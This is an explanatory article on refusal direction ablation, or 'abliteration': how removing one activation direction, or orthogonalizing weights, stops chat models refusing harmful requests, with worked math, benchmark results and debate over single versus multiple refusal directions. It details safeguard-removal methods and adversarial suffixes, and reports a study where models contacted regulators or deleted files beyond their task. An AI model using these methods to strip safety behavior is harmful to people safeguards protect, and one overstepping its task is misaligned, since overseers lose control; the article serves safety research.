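# Refusal direction ablation: what removing one activation direction takes out of a language model

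## How a chat model refuses and what an activation direction is

A chat model is a language model trained to answer users in conversation. It normally refuses requests for help with, say, a poison or a phishing campaign. In 2024, researchers showed that deleting a single direction from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, largely stopped it from refusing. This technique is called refusal direction ablation. Editing the model's weights, the fixed numbers that training produces, can make the deletion permanent. People who publish models edited this way call the procedure abliteration.

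Removing one activation direction can stop a model from refusing, but what the model loses is disputed. The direction may have been the model's only means of refusing. It may have been one of many directions that control refusal. Or it may have been only a late signal that turns the recognition of a harmful request into a refusal, in which case the model may still recognize harmful requests.

The answer matters to people who experiment on edited models. A model that refuses a question gives no evidence about what it could have answered, so FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, built *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*. The toolkit removes the safety behavior from open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), either by fine-tuning them on new examples or by ablating refusal. It then measures the models' accuracy, their compliance with harmful prompts and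 the quality of their text. FAR.AI found that in Llama 3 models, the dangerous capabilities that appear once the safeguards are removed grow with model size.

Developers have a cleaner option, the helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. OpenAI made one from GPT-4o for the experiments in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). It filtered safety-relevant queries and refusals out of the training data, then trained the model to answer every query, using a reward model (a second network that scores answers). The researchers found that safety training made no meaningful difference to emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model trained on bad answers in one narrow area to misbehave in many others.

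Researchers outside the large companies rarely have such a model, so they may use an ablated open model instead. In *ToolAlignBench*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) had models summarize and log confidential company documents, some of which contained evidence of wrongdoing. They counted how often the models contacted regulators, journalists or the police instead of keeping to the task. To isolate the effect of safety training, they ran the same scenarios on "abliterated" versions of four models. On the wrongdoing documents, Google's Gemma 3 12B contacted outsiders in 43.4% of runs, and its abliterated version did so in 6.9%. With Qwen-Coder 32B, outside contact fell only from 7.2% to 5.0%, while the overall rate of misaligned actions, which also include exporting and deleting files, rose from 52.5% to 64.1%.

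Two of the four edited models come from the Dolphin series and were probably fine-tuned, not ablated, so the comparison mixes two procedures. A larger problem is that the inference holds only if abliteration undoes safety training. An ablated model went through all of that training and then lost one direction, whereas a helpful-only model never had the training. If the other effects of safety training remain, the comparison isolates something much narrower than Keluskar and colleagues intended.

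### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is usually several thousand entries long, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. An attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

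$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after that layer's attention update but before its MLP update. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes the vector at any depth as the original token vector plus everything the attention and MLP modules have added up to that point. Because the vector is a sum, if refusal depends on one component of it, an experimenter can subtract that component and leave the rest unchanged.

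After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model generates a refusal one token at a time, like any other reply.

Software wraps the user's message in a chat template before it reaches the model. The template is a fixed pattern of special tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the reply should start. Research on refusal repeatedly refers to two positions in the wrapped message. The instruction token is the last token of the user's request. The post-instruction token is the last token of the template after the request, and so the last position the model processes before its reply. Because attention draws on all earlier tokens, the whole request can influence the vector at either position.

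Refusal comes from training. A model that has only learned to predict text does not consistently refuse requests, so developers train it in several further stages to fulfill harmless requests and turn down harmful ones, which it usually learns to do in a few stock phrases. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that refusal depends surprisingly heavily on the template. When they left out the template tokens after the request, refusal of harmful instructions dropped as follows.

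| Model | Refusal with post-instruction tokens | Refusal without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that a model may not form its refusal signal until it processes the template tokens. That is plausible for part of the effect, but most refusals remained in all three models, so the template tokens strengthen refusal without being strictly necessary for it. The result explains why experimenters usually look for a refusal direction at the post-instruction tokens. Zhao and colleagues also looked for a separate signal of harmfulness at the instruction token.

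### Concepts as directions

A vector with several thousand entries is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern of change across all the entries, and the component of an activation along a direction is a single number that measures how far the activation extends that way. It makes sense to look at directions rather than individual entries because no operation in the residual stream singles out any one entry, so there is no reason for a concept to line up with one.

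The idea that concepts correspond to directions is older than chat models. In language models from 2013, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was roughly the difference between "man" and "woman", which suggested a direction for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the idea, that every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, but it is not much help, because finding a direction for one concept in one model implies little about other concepts or models. The mathematical results in the survey do not settle whether refusal has a direction, because they cover only a network's last layer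 and experimenters often intervene much earlier. Researchers therefore have to test for a refusal direction in each model.

The usual way to find a candidate is difference-in-means. The experimenter runs a set of prompts that the model refuses and a set that it answers, records the activation at a chosen layer and token position, averages each set and subtracts:

$$r_\ell = \mathrm{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{refused prompts}) - \mathrm{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{answered prompts})$$

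Subtraction cancels what the two sets have in common and leaves everything that differs between them, which is the method's weak point. Requests for malware and requests for cake recipes differ in whether the model refuses them, but also in harmfulness, subject and very likely tone. Subtraction alone cannot separate refusal from these other differences.

Experimenters test what a candidate direction does by changing the model's activations as it runs. In activation addition, also called steering, they add a multiple of the direction, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha r$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In directional ablation, they set the component along the direction to zero, whatever its size was, so that activations no longer differ along that direction from one prompt to another. If adding a direction makes a model refuse harmless requests and ablating it stops the model refusing harmful ones,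 researchers call it a refusal direction. The name describes these effects and leaves open what the direction represents.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a weighted sum of an activation's entries, without changing the activation. It is trained on activations with known labels, and its accuracy depends heavily on which labels are used. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to distinguish white stones from black ones reached 62 to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. Probes trained to distinguish the current player's stones from the opponent's reached 99%, which showed that the model did represent the stones linearly, but relative to the current player. The choice of label also matters for refusal, because "harmful" and "refused" coincide on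 most prompts, and a probe or a difference of means can succeed under one label because of the other.

### Decodable, causal, used

Three claims about a direction are easily confused, though each is stronger than the last. A property is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations. A direction is causal if changing the activations along it changes the model's behavior. A model uses a direction if, without any intervention, the component along that direction helps determine whether the model refuses or answers a request.

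A successful probe is evidence only that a property can be decoded from the activations. As Barez and colleagues point out, activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe can succeed by detecting a different property that correlates with the labeled one. A standard check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. This guards against probes that merely memorize, but it cannot show that the model needs the information. A failed probe also proves little, since the property may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

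How accurately a probe reads information from activations is not a reliable measure of how much those activations influence the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on vision models that count objects in pictures. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. These are not chat models, so the results don't show how often the same mismatch occurs with refusal.

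Steering is better evidence of influence, but a direction that induces refusal need not be the one the model normally relies on. A large enough push can drive activations into states that never occur in normal use, and the model may then refuse through a mechanism it would not otherwise use. Activation patching is a gentler test. The experimenter takes the component along a direction from one real prompt and inserts it into the run on another, so the inserted value is at least one that the model produces by itself.

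Removing information from a model and observing the effect is a more direct test of whether the model uses it. Researchers call this amnesic probing when the direction comes from a probe, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites its main lesson, that a probe's performance need not track how much the information matters to the task. Refusal ablation is much the same operation with a direction from difference-in-means. If a model stops refusing after ablation, that is strong evidence that something along the direction was contributing to its refusals. But the ablation may also remove other information that shares the direction, and the model may represent refusal in other places too. Barez and colleagues point out that finding a direction that steers a model toward or away from refusing does not show that the direction captures refusal uniquely or completely.

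Negative results call for the same caution. If ablation leaves a behavior unchanged, the model may have a redundant representation of the deleted information or another pathway to the same output. If a probe can still separate harmful from harmless requests in an ablated model, the distinction is still decodable, but it takes a further experiment to determine whether it still affects the model's behavior.

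### Measuring refusal

To study refusal, experimenters need to be able to tell when a model has refused. The simplest method is to search the reply for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and count any match as a refusal. Zhao and colleagues use this method in most of their experiments. It works tolerably well on models that refuse in fixed wording, but it misses refusals in which the model changes the subject or lectures on ethics in its own words. It also wrongly counts as refusals replies that apologize and then comply.

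The alternative to phrase matching is a judge, a second language model that reads the request and grades the reply. A judge catches evasions that phrase matching would miss. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), the judge scores replies from 0 for a complete refusal or deflection to 100 for a direct answer, with 50 for a reply that hedges heavily. It is instructed to ignore whether the answer is correct or ethical, so a high score means only that the model answered.

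Harmful compliance is a separate quantity from refusal, because a model without a working refusal mechanism may produce gibberish, wrong instructions, or a paragraph too vague to help anyone. None of these contains a refusal phrase, so an experimenter who counts only phrases will record every one as a success for the ablation. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), which compares newer open models with their predecessors, scores refusal and harmful compliance separately. It uses WildGuard, an openly available moderation model, to detect refusals, and the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark to detect replies that carry out the harmful request. It also gives the rate of harmful replies among those that were not refusals, which is low for a model that no longer refuses but only rambles.

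On commercial services, a refusal may not come from the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes refusals written by the model from blocks by the provider's input classifier, which can stop a request before or during generation, and by a filter on the output. Of 7,664 screening prompts, the input classifier for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 blocked 794 and the model wrote refusals to 790, so about half of what a user would experience as refusals did not come from the model. Ablation affects only the refusals that the model writes, which are the only kind a user gets from an open model run without added filters.

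Finally, an edit that stops refusals by wrecking the model is of no use to anyone, so experimenters also need to know how much else has changed. A common measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original model and the edited model give to each possible next token:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Here $P$ is the original model's distribution over next tokens and $Q$ is the edited model's. The divergence is zero if the two are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose only two next tokens are possible and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Changing these to 0.8 and 0.2 gives a divergence of about 0.04, using natural logarithms, while swapping them gives about 1.76. The measure helps in choosing between edits that remove refusal equally well. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched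 Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) reports that one method of extracting directions gave a lower divergence from the base model at the same rate of refusal removal.

An edit can have a low divergence and still change the model's behavior a good deal, because experimenters average the divergence over a particular set of prompts, often ordinary harmless ones, and the edit can mainly affect prompts outside that set. The divergence also measures only the size of a change, so a change in writing style and a loss of factual accuracy can produce the same number.

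## The view that one direction carries refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported that they found one direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models. When they removed it, the models answered harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. They concluded that a one-dimensional subspace mediates refusal, meaning that a request has to act through that subspace to cause a refusal. On this view, requests for malware, a fake news story and a poison all lead to refusal by changing the same quantity inside the model, even though they have little in common as text.

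The claim that one direction carries refusal is much stronger than the claim that an edit can stop refusals. Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples also stops refusals, but it changes many weights at once and reveals little about where the model represented refusal. If a single direction mediates refusal, an experimenter can measure, increase or remove the activation along it using one number per token.

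### From steering to abliteration

Turner and colleagues introduced activation steering in 2023, and other researchers soon tried it on safety behavior. Zou and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction in Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on Meta's first LLaMA. Adding the direction raised refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points, but Zou and colleagues did not report stopping refusals of harmful ones. Rimsky and colleagues extracted a refusal direction from pairs of multiple-choice answers. Steering against it changed which option the model picked, but the model still refused when asked to write its own answer.

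Arditi and Obeso first looked at attention heads, the parts of an attention module that each fetch information from earlier tokens separately. In *Refusal mechanisms*, a forum post from December 2023, they found that patching a small set of heads in Llama 2 7B was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

The reverse experiment failed. In a comment on the post, Arditi reported that the model still strongly refused harmful prompts when they replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from a harmless prompt, and when they ablated the heads, so refusal must have had other routes. But when they averaged the signal that those heads produced and subtracted it, the refusals stopped. Refusal seemed to require a particular pattern of activation even though no single head was essential, as one would expect if many heads write the same signal into the residual stream.

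Arditi, Obeso and colleagues announced the main result on 27 April 2024 in a forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They say they first tried to trace the complete refusal circuit but got only its rough outlines, so they turned from components to features. They hypothesized that many kinds of harmful request activate the same intermediate feature, and that once it is active the model writes a refusal whatever the topic. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal and injecting it should cause refusal. Arditi and colleagues released the full paper in June and published it at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, later that year.

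The card of an edited model shared online, *Exllama v2 failspy/Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v3*, explains "abliterated" as a play on "ablate" and "obliterated". Its author coined the word to distinguish these models from "uncensored" ones, which are fine-tuned on new examples. According to the card, the model may still refuse, misunderstand a request or lecture the user about ethics. The card also refers to the "strongest refusal directions", in the plural.

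Researchers have since adopted the word "abliteration". Truong, in *LLM Abliteration Prevention Via Refusal Aliases*, uses it for the weight edit and proposes a defense against the extraction step. The defense is meant to disguise the refusal signal so that comparing two sets of prompts no longer reveals it.

### The arithmetic of removing a direction

Write the difference-in-means as $r = \mu - \nu$, where $\mu$ is the harmful mean and $\nu$ the harmless mean. Dividing it by its length gives a direction of length one, $\hat r = r / \lVert r \rVert$. Directional ablation replaces each activation $x$ with

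$$x' = x - \hat r \hat r^\top x$$

Here $\hat r^\top x$ is the component of $x$ along the direction, and multiplying it by $\hat r$ gives the vector to subtract. Arditi and colleagues perform this subtraction at every layer and token position, so no later computation can use information from that direction.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the harmful mean is $(4, 2, 1)$ and the harmless mean is $(1, 2, -3)$. Their difference is $r = (3, 0, 4)$, which has length 5, so $\hat r = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. A new activation, $(5, 1, 5)$, has component $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 5 = 7$ along $\hat r$, so ablation subtracts $7\hat r = (4.2, 0, 5.6)$ and leaves $(0.8, 1, -0.6)$.

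| Activation | Component along $\hat r$ | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful mean $(4, 2, 1)$ | 3.2 | $(2.08, 2, -1.56)$ |
| Harmless mean $(1, 2, -3)$ | −1.8 | $(2.08, 2, -1.56)$ |
| New activation $(5, 1, 5)$ | 7 | $(0.8, 1, -0.6)$ |

Ablation makes the two means identical, because they differ by exactly $r$ and ablation removes everything along $r$. The new activation still differs from this shared mean, because it also differed from the original means in directions orthogonal to $r$, and ablation leaves those differences unchanged.

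Ablation shifts harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, because it sets the component to zero and the typical harmless value is not zero. In this example, the harmless mean shifts by 1.8 units and the harmful mean by 3.2, and both end at zero, which lies between their original values. Ablation therefore gives every request a value that may be typical of neither kind, rather than simply giving harmful requests the value typical of harmless ones.

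The harmful and harmless means can still differ at other layers after ablation, because the experimenter computes $r$ at one layer and removes that same direction everywhere. For example, if $\hat r$ points along $(3, 0, 4)$ and the means at another layer differ by $(3, 1, 4)$, ablating $\hat r$ leaves a difference of $(0, 1, 0)$. Whether the model can use this remaining difference is an experimental question.

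Activation addition is simpler. Arditi and colleagues add $r$ at its full length, $x' = x + r$, at all token positions but only at the layer that $r$ came from. In the example, adding $(3, 0, 4)$ to the harmless mean gives $(4, 2, 1)$, the harmful mean. The activations therefore shift by the average difference between harmless and harmful prompts. This partly addresses the concern that steering works only by driving a model into states it would never otherwise reach.

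Weight orthogonalization builds the same deletion into the weights. Every attention and MLP module ends by multiplying some internal result $a$ by a matrix $W$ and adding the product $Wa$ to the residual stream. The edit replaces that matrix with

$$W' = W - \hat r \hat r^\top W$$

This removes the component along $\hat r$ from each column of $W$, just as directional ablation removes it from an activation. A column $(5, 1, 5)$ becomes $(0.8, 1, -0.6)$, as before. Since $Wa$ is a weighted sum of these columns, the module's output has no component along $\hat r$ for any input.

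To show that the two procedures are equivalent, let $P = I - \hat r \hat r^\top$, where $I$ is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. Ablating $x$ gives $Px$, and editing $W$ gives $PW$. Ablating a second time has no further effect, so $PP = P$. Suppose an experimenter ablates the residual stream after every update in one copy of a model, and edits every matrix that writes to the stream in another copy. These matrices include the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into their first vectors, so both copies start from the same vector.

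Suppose that at some later point both streams still contain the same vector $h$, which has no component along $\hat r$, so that $Ph = h$. The next module reads the same input in both copies and computes the same $a$. The first copy adds $Wa$ and ablates the sum, which gives

$$P(h + Wa) = Ph + PWa = h + W'a$$

The edited copy computes the right-hand side, so the streams also agree after this update. Repeating the step for each later update shows that they agree through the last layer.

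The proof holds only if every matrix that writes to the stream is edited. If one is left unedited, its output along $\hat r$ enters the stream, where all later modules can read it. The same can happen through a constant that a module adds, or through the rescaling that some designs apply to a module's output before adding it. If a model still refuses after a partial edit, the reason may simply be that the direction is still in use, so the refusals are not evidence against the one-direction view.

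### Thirteen models and two results

Arditi and colleagues tested chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, they computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless training prompts, one for every combination of layer and post-instruction token position. They then used separate validation prompts to select one direction, looking for one that stopped refusals when removed, caused them when added, and otherwise changed the model's behavior little.

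They then tested the chosen direction on requests that had not been used to choose it. The 100 harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a test set covering ten categories such as disinformation, hacking and physical harm. The 100 harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. To check for empty answers, they also had Llama Guard 2, a moderation model from Meta, judge whether each reply was safe.

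Ablating the direction suppressed refusal across the 13 models, and Llama Guard classified many of the replies as unsafe. In Llama 3 8B, the share of harmful requests refused fell from 95% to 1%. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

The researchers searched many candidate directions for one that worked, then reported results on different prompts. Using the same prompts for both would have made the procedure weak. In the earlier forum post, Arditi and colleagues also chose directions only by how well removing them stopped refusals. Adding those same directions then induced refusal, which the selection method did not guarantee.

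Coincidence is also unlikely because the models came from four companies that used different training data and safety training methods. In Llama 3 8B, the procedure removes one dimension out of 4,096, and removing an arbitrary dimension would have almost no noticeable effect.

A damaged model might also stop refusing, so Arditi and colleagues ran the edited models on standard benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects), ARC (school science questions) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). The scores for Llama 3 70B are typical.

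| Benchmark | Original | After orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 79.9 | 79.8 |
| ARC | 71.8 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 90.8 |

Differences this small are within the noise of the tests. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell more consistently. Still, a model that solves nine in ten word problems has not lost its general competence, so a loss of competence can't explain why it stopped refusing. The benchmarks are much less informative about judgment or tone, since nearly all the questions are harmless and have one short correct answer.

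Intervention experiments don't show whether the direction affects refusal when nobody intervenes. Arditi and colleagues found some evidence that it does by studying adversarial suffixes, strings of apparent gibberish that make a model comply with a harmful request when appended to it. In Qwen 1.8B, the activations for harmful requests normally had a large component along the refusal direction. The component stayed large with random text appended, but an adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level seen for harmless requests. The attention heads that wrote most strongly along the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

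Here, changing only the text reduced both the component and the refusals, as the bottleneck hypothesis predicts. This is a good result, but it comes from one suffix and one small model, and the suffix may have changed other things that also affected refusal.

### The system prompt complication

Arditi and colleagues also ran edited models on 159 requests from HarmBench, whose classifier counts a reply only if it carries out the harmful request. They tested each model with and without its default system prompt, which is text a developer puts before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. The system prompt's effect differed greatly between the two model families.

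| Edited model | Complied, with system prompt | Complied, without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |

Llama 2 complied with 36 requests with the prompt and 127 without it. Qwen complied with seven more requests with the prompt than without it.

This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the one-direction view. The edited weights cannot write along the refusal direction, whatever text the model reads, so if refusal had to pass through that direction, no system prompt could bring it back. The classifier measures compliance, not refusal, so some of the 123 failures may have been bad answers rather than refusals. But the edited model could carry out most of these requests without the prompt, so inability explains little of the gap.

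The most likely reason is the content of the prompts. Llama 2's default prompt includes lengthy instructions to avoid harmful and unethical content, while Qwen's does little more than describe the model as a helpful assistant. An edited Llama 2 may decline because it is following the prompt, through the same mechanism it would use to answer in French if instructed to. If so, ablation removed a trained habit of refusing but left the ability to decline on instruction.

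A defender of the view can accept that and restrict the claim to refusals that come from safety training. Alternatively, Llama 2 may have a second mechanism for refusing, which the safety language in the prompt strengthens. The HarmBench scores don't show which explanation is right, because the two model families differ in both their training and their prompts. Either way, the claim that ablation removes refusal should specify that this was true of requests sent without a system prompt that forbids harmful answers.

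### What the interventions establish

The experiments support the view that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal in these models on prompts like these, since removing it stopped refusals and adding it produced them. The training and test prompts were mostly blunt requests for something harmful, so a refusal to give a legal opinion or to discuss a private person might work differently. Arditi and colleagues warn that the finding may not extend to models they did not test, especially larger or later ones, and later researchers have found models in which one direction has less effect on refusal.

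It is unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or might have no simple description. Two different mechanisms could explain why deleting the direction stops refusals and adding it causes them. The model might detect harm elsewhere and then encode a decision to refuse along the direction, or the direction might itself be the model's recognition of harm, which then leads to refusal.

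It is hard to tell from induced refusals whether the direction makes a model represent a topic as harmful or only signals it to refuse. In the forum post, Arditi and colleagues asked Gemma 7B for five books on machine learning while adding the direction. It replied that listing them would be unethical and potentially harmful. Asked why gamification matters in education, it answered that gamification can be harmful and addictive. The model may have come to represent these topics as dangerous, but it might well have written the same sentences if it had only received a signal to refuse, because refusals in training data usually come with a reason, and the reason is usually harm. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs to measure the model's judgment of harm independently of whether it refuses.

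Arditi and colleagues also plotted Gemma 7B's activations along their principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. From the middle layers on, the first component alone separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, and after a certain layer it was identical to the difference in means. They took this as strong evidence that refusal is one-dimensional, but it is weaker than that, because the plot shows that a contrast between the two sets of prompts dominates the variation in activations. Since the prompts were chosen to differ in harmfulness, this would be true whether the contrast was harm, refusal or both.

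The inference also doesn't establish that the refusal direction is unique. Ablating one direction can hide others that carry refusal, because it also affects any direction that is not at right angles to it. Take $\hat r = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$ again, and suppose the model also uses the direction $(1, 0, 0)$ for refusal. Ablating $\hat r$ turns a signal of $(1, 0, 0)$ into $(0.64, 0, -0.48)$, which reduces the component along the second direction by more than a third. If the model refuses only when that component is above some threshold, ablating $\hat r$ could stop both directions from triggering refusal, and they would look like a single mediator.

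Later researchers found more refusal directions, including whole cones of them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) shows four that produce refusals in different styles when a model is steered along them. These findings challenge the claim that there is a single refusal direction more than they challenge Arditi and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments are best read as showing that, in each model tested, at least one direction is enough to control refusal of plainly harmful requests.

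### Refusal before safety training

*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) showed that models can learn to refuse before fine-tuning, contrary to what Arditi and colleagues had assumed in their forum post five months earlier. A base model has been pre-trained to predict text but not yet trained as a chat assistant. Kissane and colleagues gave three base models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, each formatted as a user's message to an assistant. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both kinds of model refused only about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

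Kissane and colleagues tested whether base models refuse by the same means as chat models. Using 32 pairs of instructions, they extracted a refusal direction from each chat model and its base model, and applied both directions to the base model. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding either direction made the base model refuse over 88% of harmful requests, and ablation almost eliminated its refusals. They concluded that in these families, chat training strengthens a mechanism that pre-training has already built.

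Their third model, LLaMA 1 7B, behaved differently. Adding a direction still induced refusals, but when the direction came from the base model, these were often what Kissane and colleagues call incompetent refusals, in which the model replies that it does not understand the request or cannot do it. Ablation did not stop the base model from refusing harmful requests. In Vicuna 7B, the chat model built on it, ablation worked with a direction extracted from Vicuna but not with one extracted from the base model. Refusal in the LLaMA 1 base model may therefore not depend on a single direction, and chat training seems to have given Vicuna a mechanism that its base model lacked.

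One explanation is the date of the training data. Meta collected LLaMA 1's web text before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, whereas Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came later and could have learned refusals from ChatGPT transcripts on the web. In the discussion under the post, other researchers doubted that the newer models were ordinary base models, and Kissane and colleagues accepted this as a limitation. Alibaba's report on Qwen2, the successor of Qwen 1.5, describes pre-training on instruction data and on synthetic text from earlier Qwen models. Google filtered Gemma 2's pre-training data for unsafe content. Kissane and colleagues also point out that LLaMA 1 is less capable and sometimes only repeats the instruction, which could explain the difference even if ChatGPT transcripts played no role.

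ChatGPT transcripts in the training data cannot fully explain these refusals, because LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests despite having seen almost no such transcripts. In a later check, Pythia 12B, an open model with a known training set, refused 13% of harmful requests. That rose to 100% when the prompt began with Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a helpful, detailed and polite assistant and does not mention safety. Many of these refusals were incompetent, and the 100% is hard to interpret without a figure for harmless requests, since a model that output "I don't understand" to every request would also score 100%.

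Commenters on the post offered a plausible account of how ordinary text could produce this. A base model continues a document, and when the document shows someone asking an assistant for help with a crime, a refusal is a likely next line. One added that the model would probably predict fewer scruples if the character being asked were a henchman. Another suggested that apologies for not knowing how to help are very common online, which would fit the incompetent refusals.

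In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues measured base models' activations along the refusal directions of the corresponding chat models and found that harmful and harmless prompts already differed. The direction therefore responds to harm before any safety training, which makes it more plausible that it represents something like harmfulness, which safety training then connects more firmly to refusing. But the base models also refuse, so the measurements are equally consistent with the direction being an early form of the refusal signal.

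The base-model results weaken the assumption that abliteration returns a model to its state before safety training. Keluskar and colleagues relied on a similar assumption when they used abliterated models to isolate the effects of that training. If pre-training already produces the direction, ablating it removes more than safety training added. The Qwen and Gemma base models refuse a good share of harmful requests before ablation and almost none after it, so an ablated chat model may well refuse less than a model that never had safety training.

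## The view that refusal has many directions

Arditi and colleagues chose each model's direction from a small set of difference-in-means candidates, so they would have missed any refusal direction outside that set. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched much more widely in seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They found many directions that stop refusals when removed and cause them when added, and some barely affect one another. They concluded that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. There is strong evidence that many directions can control refusal, but much weaker evidence that each belongs to a separate mechanism.

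### Searching by gradient descent

Gradient descent is the procedure that trains neural networks in the first place. It starts from random numbers, measures how bad the result is with a formula called a loss, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers a little to lower the loss. Wollschläger and colleagues left the model's weights alone and adjusted only the direction. Their loss is a weighted sum of three parts:

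$$\mathcal{L} = w_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ablation}} + w_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{addition}} + w_3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The ablation loss is low if removing the direction while the model processes a harmful request makes the opening of a compliant answer likely. The addition loss is low if adding the direction at one layer while the model processes a harmless request makes a refusal likely. The retain loss is the KL divergence between the original and the ablated model on harmless requests, so it penalizes a direction whose removal changes ordinary answers.

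The search needs both of the first two losses. When Wollschläger and colleagues trained a direction in Llama 3 8B on the addition loss alone, removing that direction produced harmful answers about 20% of the time. Balancing the two losses raised the rate to over 80%.

The first two losses also need example responses. Because models differ in how they word answers and refusals, Wollschläger and colleagues generated the examples from each model, using its difference-in-means direction. They ablated that direction to get the openings of compliant answers and added it to get refusals. Every direction they found therefore depends on the one they started from.

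A single direction found this way works about as well as one found by difference-in-means. On JailbreakBench, ablation scored an average of 71.9% across the seven models with the optimized directions and 72.1% with difference-in-means. The optimized directions did better when the researchers subtracted a fixed amount of the direction at one layer, scoring 70% against 66%, and they reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA less. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* summarizes the work as showing that optimized directions outperform difference-in-means, which overstates the result for ablation.

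The main advantage of searching with gradient descent is that the experimenter can add requirements. Wollschläger and colleagues could search for a direction that controls refusal and is also at right angles to one they already had. Difference-in-means gives only the candidates the averages produce, and in Qwen 2.5 7B only one of them both induced refusal and left harmless answers mostly unchanged.

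### Refusal cones

If several directions control refusal, mixtures of them might control it too. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for sets of directions in which every mixture does. They start from $N$ basis directions, $b_1$ to $b_N$, each of length one and at right angles to the others, and define a refusal cone as

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \geq 0\}$$

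leaving out the case where every coefficient is zero. A two-dimensional cone is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows, and a three-dimensional one resembles the corner of a room. Either contains infinitely many directions. The right angles prevent the search from returning nearly the same direction several times and counting it as several dimensions.

A toy model shows why the coefficients must not be negative. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are the components of a model's activations along two basis directions, and the model refuses when $a + b$ exceeds 5. A harmful request produces $a = b = 3$, and a harmless one produces $a = b = 1$. The mixture $(0.6, 0.8)$ lies inside the cone. Ablating this direction turns $(3, 3)$ into $(0.48, -0.36)$, so the total falls from 6 to 0.12 and the model answers.

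If the second coefficient is negative, as in $(0.6, -0.8)$, ablating the mixture turns $(3, 3)$ into $(3.36, 2.52)$. The total is 5.88, so the model still refuses. Adding this mixture to a harmless request also fails to cause refusal, because it raises one signal and lowers the other by more. Wollschläger and colleagues give the same reason for their constraint, saying that negative coefficients could introduce opposing effects.

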